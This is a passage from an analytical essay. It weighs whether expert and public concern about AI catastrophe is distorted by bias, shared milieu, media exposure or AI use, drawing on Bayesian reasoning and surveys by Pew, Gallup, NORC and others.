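| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 25% |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

Bias of this kind can make the testimony worthless, but it can't lower the listener's estimate below the 10% they started with unless experts are more likely to voice concern when the risk is low than when it is high. A listener who had already moved to 25% because of the testimony should come back down, so a debunking argument can substantially lower someone's current estimate. It might also lower the starting figure if the 10% came from listening to other people in the same community.

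The same calculation applies to experts who are not concerned. Without any bias, an expert is unconcerned with probability 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. The ratio is 0.5, so the listener's probability that the risk is high falls from 10% to about 5%. If shares and salaries made half of all experts unconcerned regardless of the actual risk, the probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.9. The ratio would be 0.78, and the listener's probability should fall only to about 8%.

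People who disagree with their group's prevailing view keep their full credibility in this calculation. If half of a group's members would be concerned whatever the evidence, an unconcerned member must be in the half who judge for themselves, so their opinion still has a ratio of 0.5. Likewise, a concerned expert in a group biased towards calm keeps the full ratio of 3. This is one reason to give extra weight to Bengio's concern, since his attachment to his life's work should have kept him calm.

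### Ten experts from one milieu

If ten experts judged independently, a listener could multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten concerned experts with a ratio of 3 each would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the listener's probability from 10% to above 99.9%. Ten real experts' concern does not justify that much certainty, because their judgments are not independent. They read the same papers and go to the same conferences.

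Barnett's *Belief Dependence* starts with a case in which you are cheating on a logic exam. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad, who are each as good at logic as she is, have both written the opposite. You remember seeing Chad copy from Beth, so the two-to-one majority is less decisive than it seems. Barnett proposes that the weight of Beth and Chad's agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it. If knowing Beth's answer lets you predict Chad's with certainty, the two answers together count for no more than one.

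Opinions can be dependent even when nobody has copied anyone or reasoned badly. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should treat the two answers as about equally likely, because there are only two sources of information. Similarly, if a thousand researchers are worried because they all accept the same argument about AI systems seeking power, and would all be wrong if it failed, their number adds little to the argument.

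The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on others can still contribute something. Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. Barnett accepts that this could give Chad's answer some weight, and he allows for degrees of dependence. Goldman also doubts that we should go by how many people hold a view, and one of his examples is a guru with slavish followers. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that isn't true in general, though it agrees that going by numbers is often a bad idea.

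The invented example shows how much the type of dependence matters. In each row below, all ten experts are concerned and the listener starts at 10%.

| How the ten experts came to be concerned | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 59,049 | Above 99.9% |
| Each had a separate 50% chance of being concerned whatever the truth | 17.8 | 66% |
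| Nine copied the tenth, who had no bias | 3 | 25% |
| There was a 50% chance that their shared milieu made all ten concerned whatever the truth | 1.006 | 10.1% |

In the last row, ten concerned experts change the listener's estimate less than one concerned expert did in the earlier calculation. If the risk is high and they judge independently, the chance that all ten are concerned is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the milieu explains complete agreement much better than the risk does. If three of the ten were unconcerned, the listener would know that the milieu had not determined everyone's view, and the seven concerned experts would be far more persuasive than all ten were. A group's opinions are therefore better evidence about the risk when the group tolerates dissent.

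Selection can also produce agreement, without distorting anybody's judgement. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan's point about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experiences they want. Most philosophers think the thought experiment refutes the theory that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among professionals is less impressive than it looks. AI safety may have the same problem, because people who find its arguments weak have little reason to work in it.

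### What a debunker has to establish

Someone who wants to discount experts' concern about AI because of their immersion has to establish several facts:

1. A specific kind of immersion makes people more concerned about a specific harm. A correlation won't do, since it could be a selection effect.
2. The immersion would produce concern about as often if the risk were low. Access to an unreleased model may fail this condition, since what employees see depends on what the model does.
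3. The influence still sustains the concern. If experts have since found good reasons, how they first became worried is a matter for their biographers.
4. The influence is large enough to matter. The debunker needs at least a rough idea of how many experts would be concerned anyway, and whether their errors are shared.
5. Unconcerned experts are not subject to an equally strong influence in the other direction. Otherwise the listener should discount both groups.

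Kahane uses the example of the philosopher Peter Singer to illustrate the risk of neglecting the other side. Singer suspects that traditional views on euthanasia survive only because Christianity dominated society for so long. But Friedrich Nietzsche, who also blamed Christianity for distorting morality, would have said the same of Singer's own utilitarianism.

Whether researchers' concern depends on the actual risk is probably the hardest of these facts to establish, because nobody can observe how worried they would be if AI were safe. The nearest substitute is to check whether their concern responds to evidence. Bengio became worried after AI systems performed much better than he had expected, which suggests that his concern depends at least partly on what AI can do. As a better test, researchers could write down, before an experiment on AI behaviour, how each possible result would change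 their estimates of catastrophic risk. If their estimates went up whatever the result, other people would have little reason to treat their concern as evidence.

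## Screen time, internet use and media exposure

In many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less likely to be mainly concerned about AI than those online several times a day or less, the opposite of what we would expect if screen time made people afraid of AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report this pattern in *Concern and excitement about AI*, using a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. The survey asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. The gap between the two groups of internet users was particularly large in Greece, where 20% of the constant users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of the others.

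Age probably explains much of this gap. Among Greeks aged 50 and over, 59% were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34, and young people tend to be online more. But for age to explain the whole gap, the two groups of internet users would have to differ very sharply in age. If concern depended only on age, and every Greek adult belonged to one of these two age groups, only about 5% of the constant users and about 83% of the others would have to be 50 or over.

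Education may explain some of the rest, because people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries. Constant users may also use AI more, and people who dislike new technology may stay offline. Pew's comparison by internet use doesn't control for any of these factors. Time online could therefore make people slightly more concerned, with the effect hidden because the heaviest users are young, but nothing in the survey suggests this.

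The question was also about AI in daily life, so the survey says little about belief in catastrophe.

National averages provide even less evidence of a link. The University of Zurich's *AI Widening Digital Divide between Generations* reports that people in Switzerland spend an average of 5.7 hours a day online and that most of them are worried about AI. These two figures don't show whether the worried people are the ones who spend the most time online.

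### Hours on social media

No published study appears to have compared logged screen time, or hours spent gaming, with beliefs about AI catastrophe. The closest is *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* (Montag and Elhai, 2025), a German survey of 956 social media users. Participants estimated how many minutes a day they spent on social media, for work and privately. Their fear of AI was measured by agreement with three statements: that they feared AI, that it would cause many job losses, and that "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind".

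The survey also tested for problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction. The correlations below are adjusted for age, and 0 means no link.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Time on social media and fear of AI | −0.005 | −0.071 |
| Time on social media and acceptance of AI | 0.135 | 0.089 |
| Problematic use and fear of AI | 0.107 | 0.023 |
| Problematic use and acceptance of AI | 0.266 | 0.118 |

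People who spent more time on social media were no more afraid of AI, and they were slightly more likely to trust it and expect it to benefit humanity. Given the sample sizes, the results are hard to reconcile with a correlation between time and fear above about 0.09 for men or 0.02 for women. *Artificial intelligence in veterinary education* similarly found that, among 338 students in Spain and Portugal, those who spent more hours a day on social media had slightly more positive attitudes to AI (a correlation of 0.157).

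The German result has two weaknesses as a test of the everyday claim. People are bad at estimating their own screen time, and such errors usually make a real link look weaker. The fear score also combines three different beliefs, so someone sure that AI will destroy jobs but not humanity can score as high as someone with the opposite view. A study that measured use from phone records and reported the statement about destroying humankind separately would be much more informative.

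Only problematic use among men had a clear link with fear, and the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.107, meaning that one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The same men were also more accepting of AI, which is hard to explain if their habits had simply frightened them. Montag and Elhai suggest that negative emotions may be part of both problematic use and fear of AI, or that people who fear AI check social media to escape the feeling, in which case the fear would come before the screen time.

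### General anxiety is a separate question

Advice to use phones less is usually about anxiety, not beliefs about AI. Many studies have linked heavy phone use to anxiety, but most relied on people's own estimates of their use. *Effects of Smartphone Use on Sleep and Mental Health in Young Adults* (Bild, Rossa and colleagues, 2025) instead used a week of screen time data from the phones of young adults who slept badly. The correlation between screen time and anxiety was close to zero (−0.035). The sample had only 99 people, 13 of them without screen data, so a modest link in either direction remains possible.

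The anxiety questionnaire asked whether people had felt fearful or overwhelmed by worries in the past seven days. Someone could answer yes because of exams or rent, so even a strong link to anxiety would not show whether technology immersion shapes beliefs about AI risk.

Anxiety could confound any link between compulsive scrolling and fear of AI. *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, a study of 704 Hungarians by Rozsa, Bandi and colleagues, found that people who were more sensitive to anxiety had more negative attitudes towards AI. If anxious people are also more prone to compulsive scrolling, a survey could find that compulsive scrollers are more afraid of AI even if scrolling had no effect on their views.

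### Whether content matters more than hours

A measure of screen time counts an hour of cookery videos the same as an hour of interviews about human extinction. The best-known theory of how media content shapes beliefs is cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed in the 1970s. He thought that television repeated the same kinds of story, and that years of this repetition, more than any single persuasive programme, gradually led heavy viewers to see the world as television showed it.

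Researchers test the theory by first establishing what television shows and then comparing the beliefs of heavy and light viewers. The classic example is violence, which is far more common on television than in life. As Abdallah and Jöckel describe, people who watched more television were more likely to believe that they lived in a mean and dangerous world.

The effect is real but small. A 2021 meta-analysis by Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined 3,842 results from 406 independent samples, going back to the 1970s, and found an overall effect of 0.107. If people were divided into equal halves by how much they watch, and again by how strongly they hold a belief that television encourages, about 55% of the heavy viewers would be in the half that holds the belief more strongly, compared with about 45% of the light viewers.

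*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found a similar overall effect for social media, 0.123 across 66 samples. Exposure to specific types of content had a stronger effect than general social media use, whereas in the television studies total viewing had a stronger effect than viewing of particular genres, although that difference shrank over time.

A plausible reason is that television viewers once had only a few channels, so the hours they watched were a good guide to what they saw. Social media platforms choose posts for each user, and two people who both scroll for three hours may see entirely different posts. This favours the critics who blame immersion in ideas over those who blame screens. But the pooled studies cover many attitudes and beliefs, and cultivation theory predicts fear of AI only if the stories people see about AI are mostly frightening.

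### News about AI

News stories about AI have often been favourable. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that 55% of the 2020 US coverage they examined presented AI as a source of social progress, 33% presented it as a Pandora's box (a danger that might get out of control), and some stories did both.

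Researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. People who followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive of AI over those six months than people who rarely followed it. The difference was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after adjustment for their earlier views, age, education, politics and other factors. Total television viewing did not predict any change in support for AI.

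Followers of technology news were more likely to mention both progress and danger when asked what came to mind about AI. So the news may have made the dangers more familiar without making people oppose the technology. The scale measured support for developing AI, funding research on it and not banning it. Only 56 of the 1,936 people mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world.

A Dutch study is a more direct test, because it measured what the news contained as well as how often people followed it. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT between January and October 2023 for *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025). A language model classified each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. Over the same months, the researchers surveyed a panel about ChatGPT four times, with 1,212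 people in the first survey and 750 in the last.

They estimated each person's exposure by multiplying three numbers for every news outlet and adding up the results:

exposure = Σ (days a week the person used the outlet × its articles on ChatGPT × their tone)

For example, suppose someone read a newspaper five days a week, and in the four weeks before a survey it ran 20 articles in which a fifth of the sentences about ChatGPT were negative. That newspaper would add 5 × 20 × 0.2 = 20 to the person's exposure to negative coverage.

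The share of negative sentences in coverage of ChatGPT fell slightly, and the audience's average view of whether ChatGPT would make society worse (1) or better (7) was 3.58 in the first of these surveys and 3.59 in the last. The researchers had expected a moral panic, in which coverage grows more hostile and the audience follows. People who saw more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the predicted share who would have by the next survey was 54% with high exposure and 45% with low exposure. But exposure to negative, neutral or positive coverage had no significant effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to be good for society.

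This is decent evidence that ordinary news coverage didn't frighten Dutch readers in 2023, but weaker evidence about the effect of frightening coverage, since there was little of it. Dubèl and colleagues also inferred exposure from people's usual reading habits, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had read a particular article.

Other surveys mostly agree that people who use more news and social media aren't more hostile to AI. Choi, Lee and colleagues found that US adults who got more information about AI from the media supported it more strongly. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues used US surveys from 2024 and 2025 and found that people who used social media more had slightly more favourable views of AI scientists. Media habits and political ideology together accounted for 49% of the variation in views of climate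 scientists, but only 17% for AI scientists in 2024 and 7% in 2025. So far, media use seems to matter much less for people's opinions of AI than for their opinions of climate science.

Results can differ when researchers ask about risk instead of support. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites a study in which people who paid more attention to content about AI saw greater economic risks, such as losing jobs to it. Surveys can't fully separate the effect of coverage from the interest that led people to it, so *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* randomly assigned the headlines people read.

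### Science fiction

Science fiction fans tend to like AI, which counts against the suggestion that *The Terminator* taught people to fear it. In the first round of the 2020 US survey, 67% of frequent viewers of science fiction favoured developing AI further, compared with 55% of non-viewers, according to UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors*.

Selection effects or confounders probably explain most of this gap. When Brewer and colleagues controlled for factors such as sex, education, income and interest in technology news, science fiction viewing was no longer significantly associated with support for AI. It also didn't predict later changes in support.

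*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) comes closer to measuring belief in catastrophe. It reports a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults and combines three answers into a measure of perceived risk: whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI, and whether AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. People who thought reality matched science fiction saw only slightly more risk. They also trusted AI more, as did self-identified science fiction fans.

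Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh's review of nine studies, *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that hostile portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. This claim covers only hostile portrayals. A frightening film could make its audience more afraid even if fans of the genre, who also watch films with friendly robots, are calmer overall than other people.

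The 2020 panel also provides tentative evidence that talking with others may affect support for AI. Among people who watched a lot of science fiction, those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues became less supportive of AI than those who seldom did. Talking made little difference among people who rarely watched the genre. Brewer and colleagues did not record the conversations, and the combinations of viewing, talking and following the news that they tested added less than 1% to the explained variation. Still, the combination of viewing and talking is closer to what critics such as Cegłowski have in mind than a count of hours is.

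## What surveys show about people who use AI

In almost every country where Gallup has asked, the people who use AI most are the least anxious about it. Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries and published the first results in September 2026. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that 68% of daily users in the United States were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it.

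In these figures, the most worried Americans are those who have tried AI but don't use it every day, so worry doesn't fall steadily as use rises. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Americans, chance could explain either of the six-point gaps, but it probably doesn't explain the 12-point gap between daily and less frequent users. If the pattern is real, the middle group may be the most worried because it includes people who tried AI, disliked it and mostly stopped.

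The wording of the question also matters. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many of them refused to choose between feeling hopeful and feeling worried. One South African proudly called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee of his company and also said "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. Someone who said yes to worry could also be happy and curious, and the answer doesn't show how worried they were, or about what. Gallup put these questions only to people who had heard of AI, so the 74% describes people who had heard of it but hadn't tried it.

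"Daily" is also a broad category. The 68% combines people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day, and in the test interviews these two groups felt quite differently about it.

Gallup doesn't know why AI use and comfort with AI are linked. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable may use it more. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, who calls causality "the biggest unanswered question". Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that randomly assigns AI use.

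### Worried countries with many users

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that most of the world is more hopeful about AI than worried. On average, 72% of the people Gallup interviewed felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones everywhere surveyed except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

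People in rich Western countries were the most worried about AI. Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* lists the shares: 74% in the United States, 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in the United Kingdom, 61% in New Zealand, 60% in Ireland and 57% in Malta. Only 32% of Americans have never tried AI, compared with a median of 57% across the 37 countries. Gallup calls this combination of worry and experience the paradox of the worried West.

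People who use AI every day may worry less than others in their country, while something about the country makes everyone there worry more than people elsewhere. American daily users (68%) are slightly more worried than Dutch people who have heard of AI (67%). If all other Americans had been only as worried as the daily users, the national figure would have fallen from 74% to 68%, and the United States would still have ranked first for worry. Differences in use are too weakly linked to worry to explain why Americans are so worried.

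Countries with higher AI use are not reliably more worried about it. Singapore, China and Israel all have a larger share of daily users than the United States (23%), and people in those three countries are mostly positive about AI. In Vietnam, only 12% use AI daily, and more than 90% expect it to improve daily life.

One thing that might make a whole country more worried is the threat to well-paid work. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), which also covers 37 countries, found that people in richer countries were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. About seven in ten adults or more expected this in Australia, South Korea and the United States. South Korea is not a Western country, which suggests that wealth matters as well as being Western.

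Politics may also influence attitudes to AI. Husan Chahal, a researcher on AI risk quoted by Cave, says that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. Diego-Rosell suggests that stress about other things may affect how people feel about AI, which could apply in Egypt and Palestine. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds distrust of AI companies concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, where people presumably share a lot of news and commentary. Gallup's survey can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't yet include France or Germany, which would help show whether the worry is common across Western countries or mainly in English-speaking ones.

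### Why age groups suggest the opposite

In June 2026, Pew published figures that seemed to contradict Gallup's later finding. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. In *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried*, Randal Olson, who co-founded a company that builds AI products, drew the much stronger conclusion that the American adults who use chatbots most are the most convinced that AI will do harm.

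Pew's results by age show that young adults use chatbots more and are more pessimistic, but not whether the pessimistic young adults are the ones who use chatbots. Inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups is called the ecological fallacy.

Invented numbers show how badly it can go wrong. Suppose 60% of young people use AI, and 45% of young users and 55% of young non-users are worried. The share of all young people who are worried is then

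0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 55% = 49%.

If 25% of old people use AI, and 30% of those users and 40% of non-users are worried, then 37.5% of old people are worried overall (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 40%). In this example, users worry less than non-users in both age groups. Young people still worry more overall, even though more of them use AI, because they worry more than old people whether or not they use it.

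The same totals could come from a population in which users worry more:

| | Use AI | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, users calmer | 60% | 45% | 55% | 49% |
| Old, users calmer | 25% | 30% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Young, users more worried | 60% | 55% | 40% | 49% |
| Old, users more worried | 25% | 45% | 35% | 37.5% |

Pew's age breakdown gives only AI use and worry among everyone in each age group, so readers can't use it to tell the two populations apart.

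Pew's own report would support the opposite headline if Olson had grouped people by income:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |

Upper-income people use chatbots as much as people under 30 do, but they are the least pessimistic income group. Asian Americans use chatbots more than any other racial or ethnic group in the survey, at 70%, and only 24% of them expect a negative effect. These comparisons are no better as evidence about individual users than the one by age, but they show that the headline depended on which group was chosen.

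Even the pattern by age is weaker than it looks. Olson reports that 31% of adults under 30 and 34% of those aged 30 to 49 use a chatbot every day, so the youngest adults aren't the heaviest users by that measure. Older people were also more often unsure what AI would do. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 52% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with about 44% in each of the three older groups. Chatbot use falls from 61% to 23% across those three groups, while pessimism stays about the same.

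To explain why adults under 30 stand out, Olson points to the job market, where unemployment among recent graduates has risen to nearly 6% and employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. This explanation is sensible, but it is about age rather than AI use, since a 23-year-old who has never used a chatbot has the same trouble finding a first job.

### Comparing individual people

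Finding out whether users worry more requires grouping people by their own use of AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) groups 1,090 US adults this way. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed them on its own panel in November 2025.

| Personal use of AI | AI will make society worse | AI will make society better | Some or a lot of trust in AI's information |
|---|---|---|---|
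| Daily | 31% | 66% | 80% |
| Weekly | 47% | 50% | 73% |
| Occasional | 63% | 30% | 56% |
| Never | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Occasional users are about as pessimistic about AI as people who never use it, and only people who use it at least weekly are less pessimistic. An August survey found a similar pattern, with 34% of daily users and 61% of non-users expecting AI to make society worse. In November, 52% of adults under 30 expected AI to make society worse, about the same as the 54% of all adults who did.

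Google reports an even larger difference in *From experimental to essential* (2026), based on a survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries that the company carried out with the polling firm Ipsos. Among people who used AI a lot, 14% were more concerned about the risks than excited about the possibilities, compared with 31% of all users and 71% of non-users.

The gap between the heaviest users and non-users is 57 points in Google's survey, 34 in NORC's and 6 in Gallup's American figures. Differences in the questions probably account for much of the spread, though the samples also differ. Google asked whether excitement or worry was stronger, so a heavy user who is somewhat worried and very excited counts as excited in Google's survey but as worried in Gallup's. This would fit with regular users having many of the same worries as everyone else but also seeing benefits that outweigh them. Gallup's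 small gap is more relevant than Google's large one to whether AI use removes fear.

Google and Microsoft sell AI and would like to show that people who try it come to like it. Their funding probably didn't produce the finding that users view AI more favorably, because NORC found the same thing, as did the Annenberg Public Policy Center when it asked about harm to the country. The funding may have influenced which results got attention. Google's article opens with worldwide optimism and mentions near the end that only 33% of Americans were more excited than concerned.

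None of the figures so far is adjusted for differences between people who use AI and people who don't. In the invented example, if the two age groups were the same size, about 41% of all users and 45% of all non-users would be worried. The gap is 10 points within each age group but under 5 when the groups are combined, because users tend to be younger and the young worry more. If the difference between young and old were bigger, the combined gap could reverse.

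Rafe and Das adjusted their Pew data from August 2024 for age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology, among other things. Users of generative AI still expected AI to have a better effect on the country over the next 20 years than non-users did. The coefficient was −0.539 on a scale where lower numbers are more positive, so users had about 1.7 times the odds (e^0.539) of giving a more positive answer. For example, if 20% of a group of non-users expected a positive effect, about 30% of otherwise similar users would. Women had more negative expectations, by almost as much (0.472).

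*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concerns about AI varied with their experience of chatbots, their trust in science, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Someone who welcomes new technology may use AI more and worry about it less, without either one causing the other. Adjusting for age, income and ideology doesn't remove such differences in outlook, because these variables capture them only roughly.

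Worry about AI may also keep people from using it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examined two rounds of a UK government survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 adults in total. Overall, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health or the environment, and people's views of AI's risks to society predicted women's use better than men's. The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, a foundation, funds the research programme behind the study.

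Stephany and Duszynski think that concern discourages women from using AI, and that this concern may be a reasonable response to harms nobody has fixed. If they are right, AI users are calmer partly because of a selection effect, since worried people avoid AI. But the researchers surveyed different people each year. They matched people in the first round with similar people in the second, which can't show that a particular woman became less worried and then started using AI.

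Gottfried and colleagues also asked Americans who don't use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, a larger share than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. None of the five reasons Pew offered was that AI might harm society, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots for that reason.

### Worry, trust and expected benefit

Trust in AI and fear of it can vary separately, though many reports treat them as opposites. In NORC's survey, occasional users were far more likely than people who never use AI to trust its information (56% against 20%), yet almost equally likely to think it would make society worse. Gallup's American figures are similar. According to Punto Informatico, 45% of daily users had a lot of or complete trust in AI's accuracy, compared with 8% of people who had never used it, a gap of 37 points. The gap in worry between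 the same groups was 6 points.

Both surveys asked only about the information AI provides. Diego-Rosell told Gault that trust could also mean believing that AI is safe, fair, protective of privacy and likely to act in people's interests. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers every day can learn a lot about their accuracy but very little about most of these other qualities.

People who trust AI to be accurate could even be more concerned about catastrophic risk than people who don't. An AI system would have to be highly competent to take control from people, so evidence that AI gets things right may be a reason for more concern. Bengio reacted in roughly this way when ChatGPT performed better than he had expected. A user who finds AI unreliable may worry about bad medical advice and, for the same reason, dismiss the idea of a takeover.

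People can expect AI to be helpful and still distrust it or worry about it. In 35 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more people thought AI would help their country than trusted its answers. People also judge AI's benefits to themselves separately from its effects on everyone else. In the Pew survey, 30% of US adults, or about three-fifths of chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. But 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society. A programmer who finishes work an hour early by using AI can reasonably fear what it will do to the next generation of programmers.

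### P(doom) among the public

The surveys that divide people by their use of AI measure worry, excitement or expected impact, not P(doom).

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more interested in new technology and had more experience of it had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views, so general temperament might explain some of the link between technology and optimism.

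Despite the title, participants didn't give probabilities, so some who disagreed may still have put the chance of a takeover at 5%. The scale for familiarity with technology covers technology in general, not how often people use AI. The study also dates from June 2023. Since then, AI has become far more capable, and in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, most Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human survival.

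*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The audience answered before the event began, so the event can't have raised these estimates, but an evening about AI and extinction attracts people who already take the idea seriously. Their estimates are little evidence of what the public believes, and none of whether using AI raises or lowers P(doom).

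In a useful survey, researchers would ask a random sample of adults to estimate the probability of serious harm from AI and to report how often they use AI and how much they have read about its risks. They could then check whether daily users give lower estimates than non-users who have read the same amount.

### Whether people who know more worry less

People can use AI a lot without knowing how it works, and researchers have measured knowledge in ways that give different results. The simplest measure is how much people have heard about AI. In Pew's American survey, 39% of those who had heard a lot expected AI to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little and 25% of those who had heard nothing. The last figure is low because half of that group said they weren't sure. Among people with a definite view, the shares expecting harm were about 43%, 48% and 51%, respectively.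 The figures for people who had heard nothing are very rough because there were only 127 of them in the survey.

In around half of the 37 countries in a global Pew Research Center survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect it to reduce employment. People who had heard less were generally more likely to be unsure. Hearing about AI may therefore help people form an opinion without making their opinions more negative.

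Another method is to ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a research series with Bentley University, found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% to 47%. The rise in self-rated knowledge may not have caused the rise in negative views. A trend for a whole population has the same weakness as a comparison of age groups, and bad news about jobs could have turned people against AI whether or not they had learned more about it.

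Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured people's knowledge of AI with tests instead of self-ratings in most of their research. They first asked several groups of people to predict the result. Among 301 online participants, 64% expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more, and only 17% expected them to want to use it less. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more.

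In these studies, people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. Undergraduates who scored lower on a 25-question test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another study, people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. Across 27 countries, those with lower levels of AI expertise were also more open to AI.

Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how AI works may be amazed that it can predict whether a joke is funny, as though it had a sense of humour, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in data is less impressed. To test this explanation, the researchers varied the task. When a task seemed to need human qualities, participants who knew less about AI were keener for AI to do it. The relationship reversed for other tasks.

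Participants who knew less about AI tended to be more eager to use it but also more afraid of its effect on humanity, and they thought it less capable and less ethical. If technical knowledge were all that mattered, heavy users would be more afraid than other people, because they would tend to know less. Gallup and NORC found the opposite. Either another influence outweighs knowledge, such as worried people avoiding AI, or the pattern in these studies doesn't hold in the general population.

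The tests covered technical knowledge, good practice and regulation, so someone could score high without having studied the arguments for catastrophic risk. The differences in score among students and online participants are also weak evidence about researchers who build AI for a living.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. In their own survey, Li and colleagues gave 960 US adults short stories about things going wrong with an imaginary chatbot. Participants were well aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that begin with the developers, such as the misuse of people's data. People who use chatbots daily get plenty of practice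 at noticing mistakes in the answers, so their relative calm is better evidence about those mistakes than about how companies train and release AI.

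## Whether using AI changes beliefs about its risks

In the best experiment so far, people who did a few work tasks with ChatGPT became less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Surveys like Gallup's can't show whether using AI made people less worried. To find out, researchers have to assign some people to use AI and others not to, or at least question the same people before and after they start using it.

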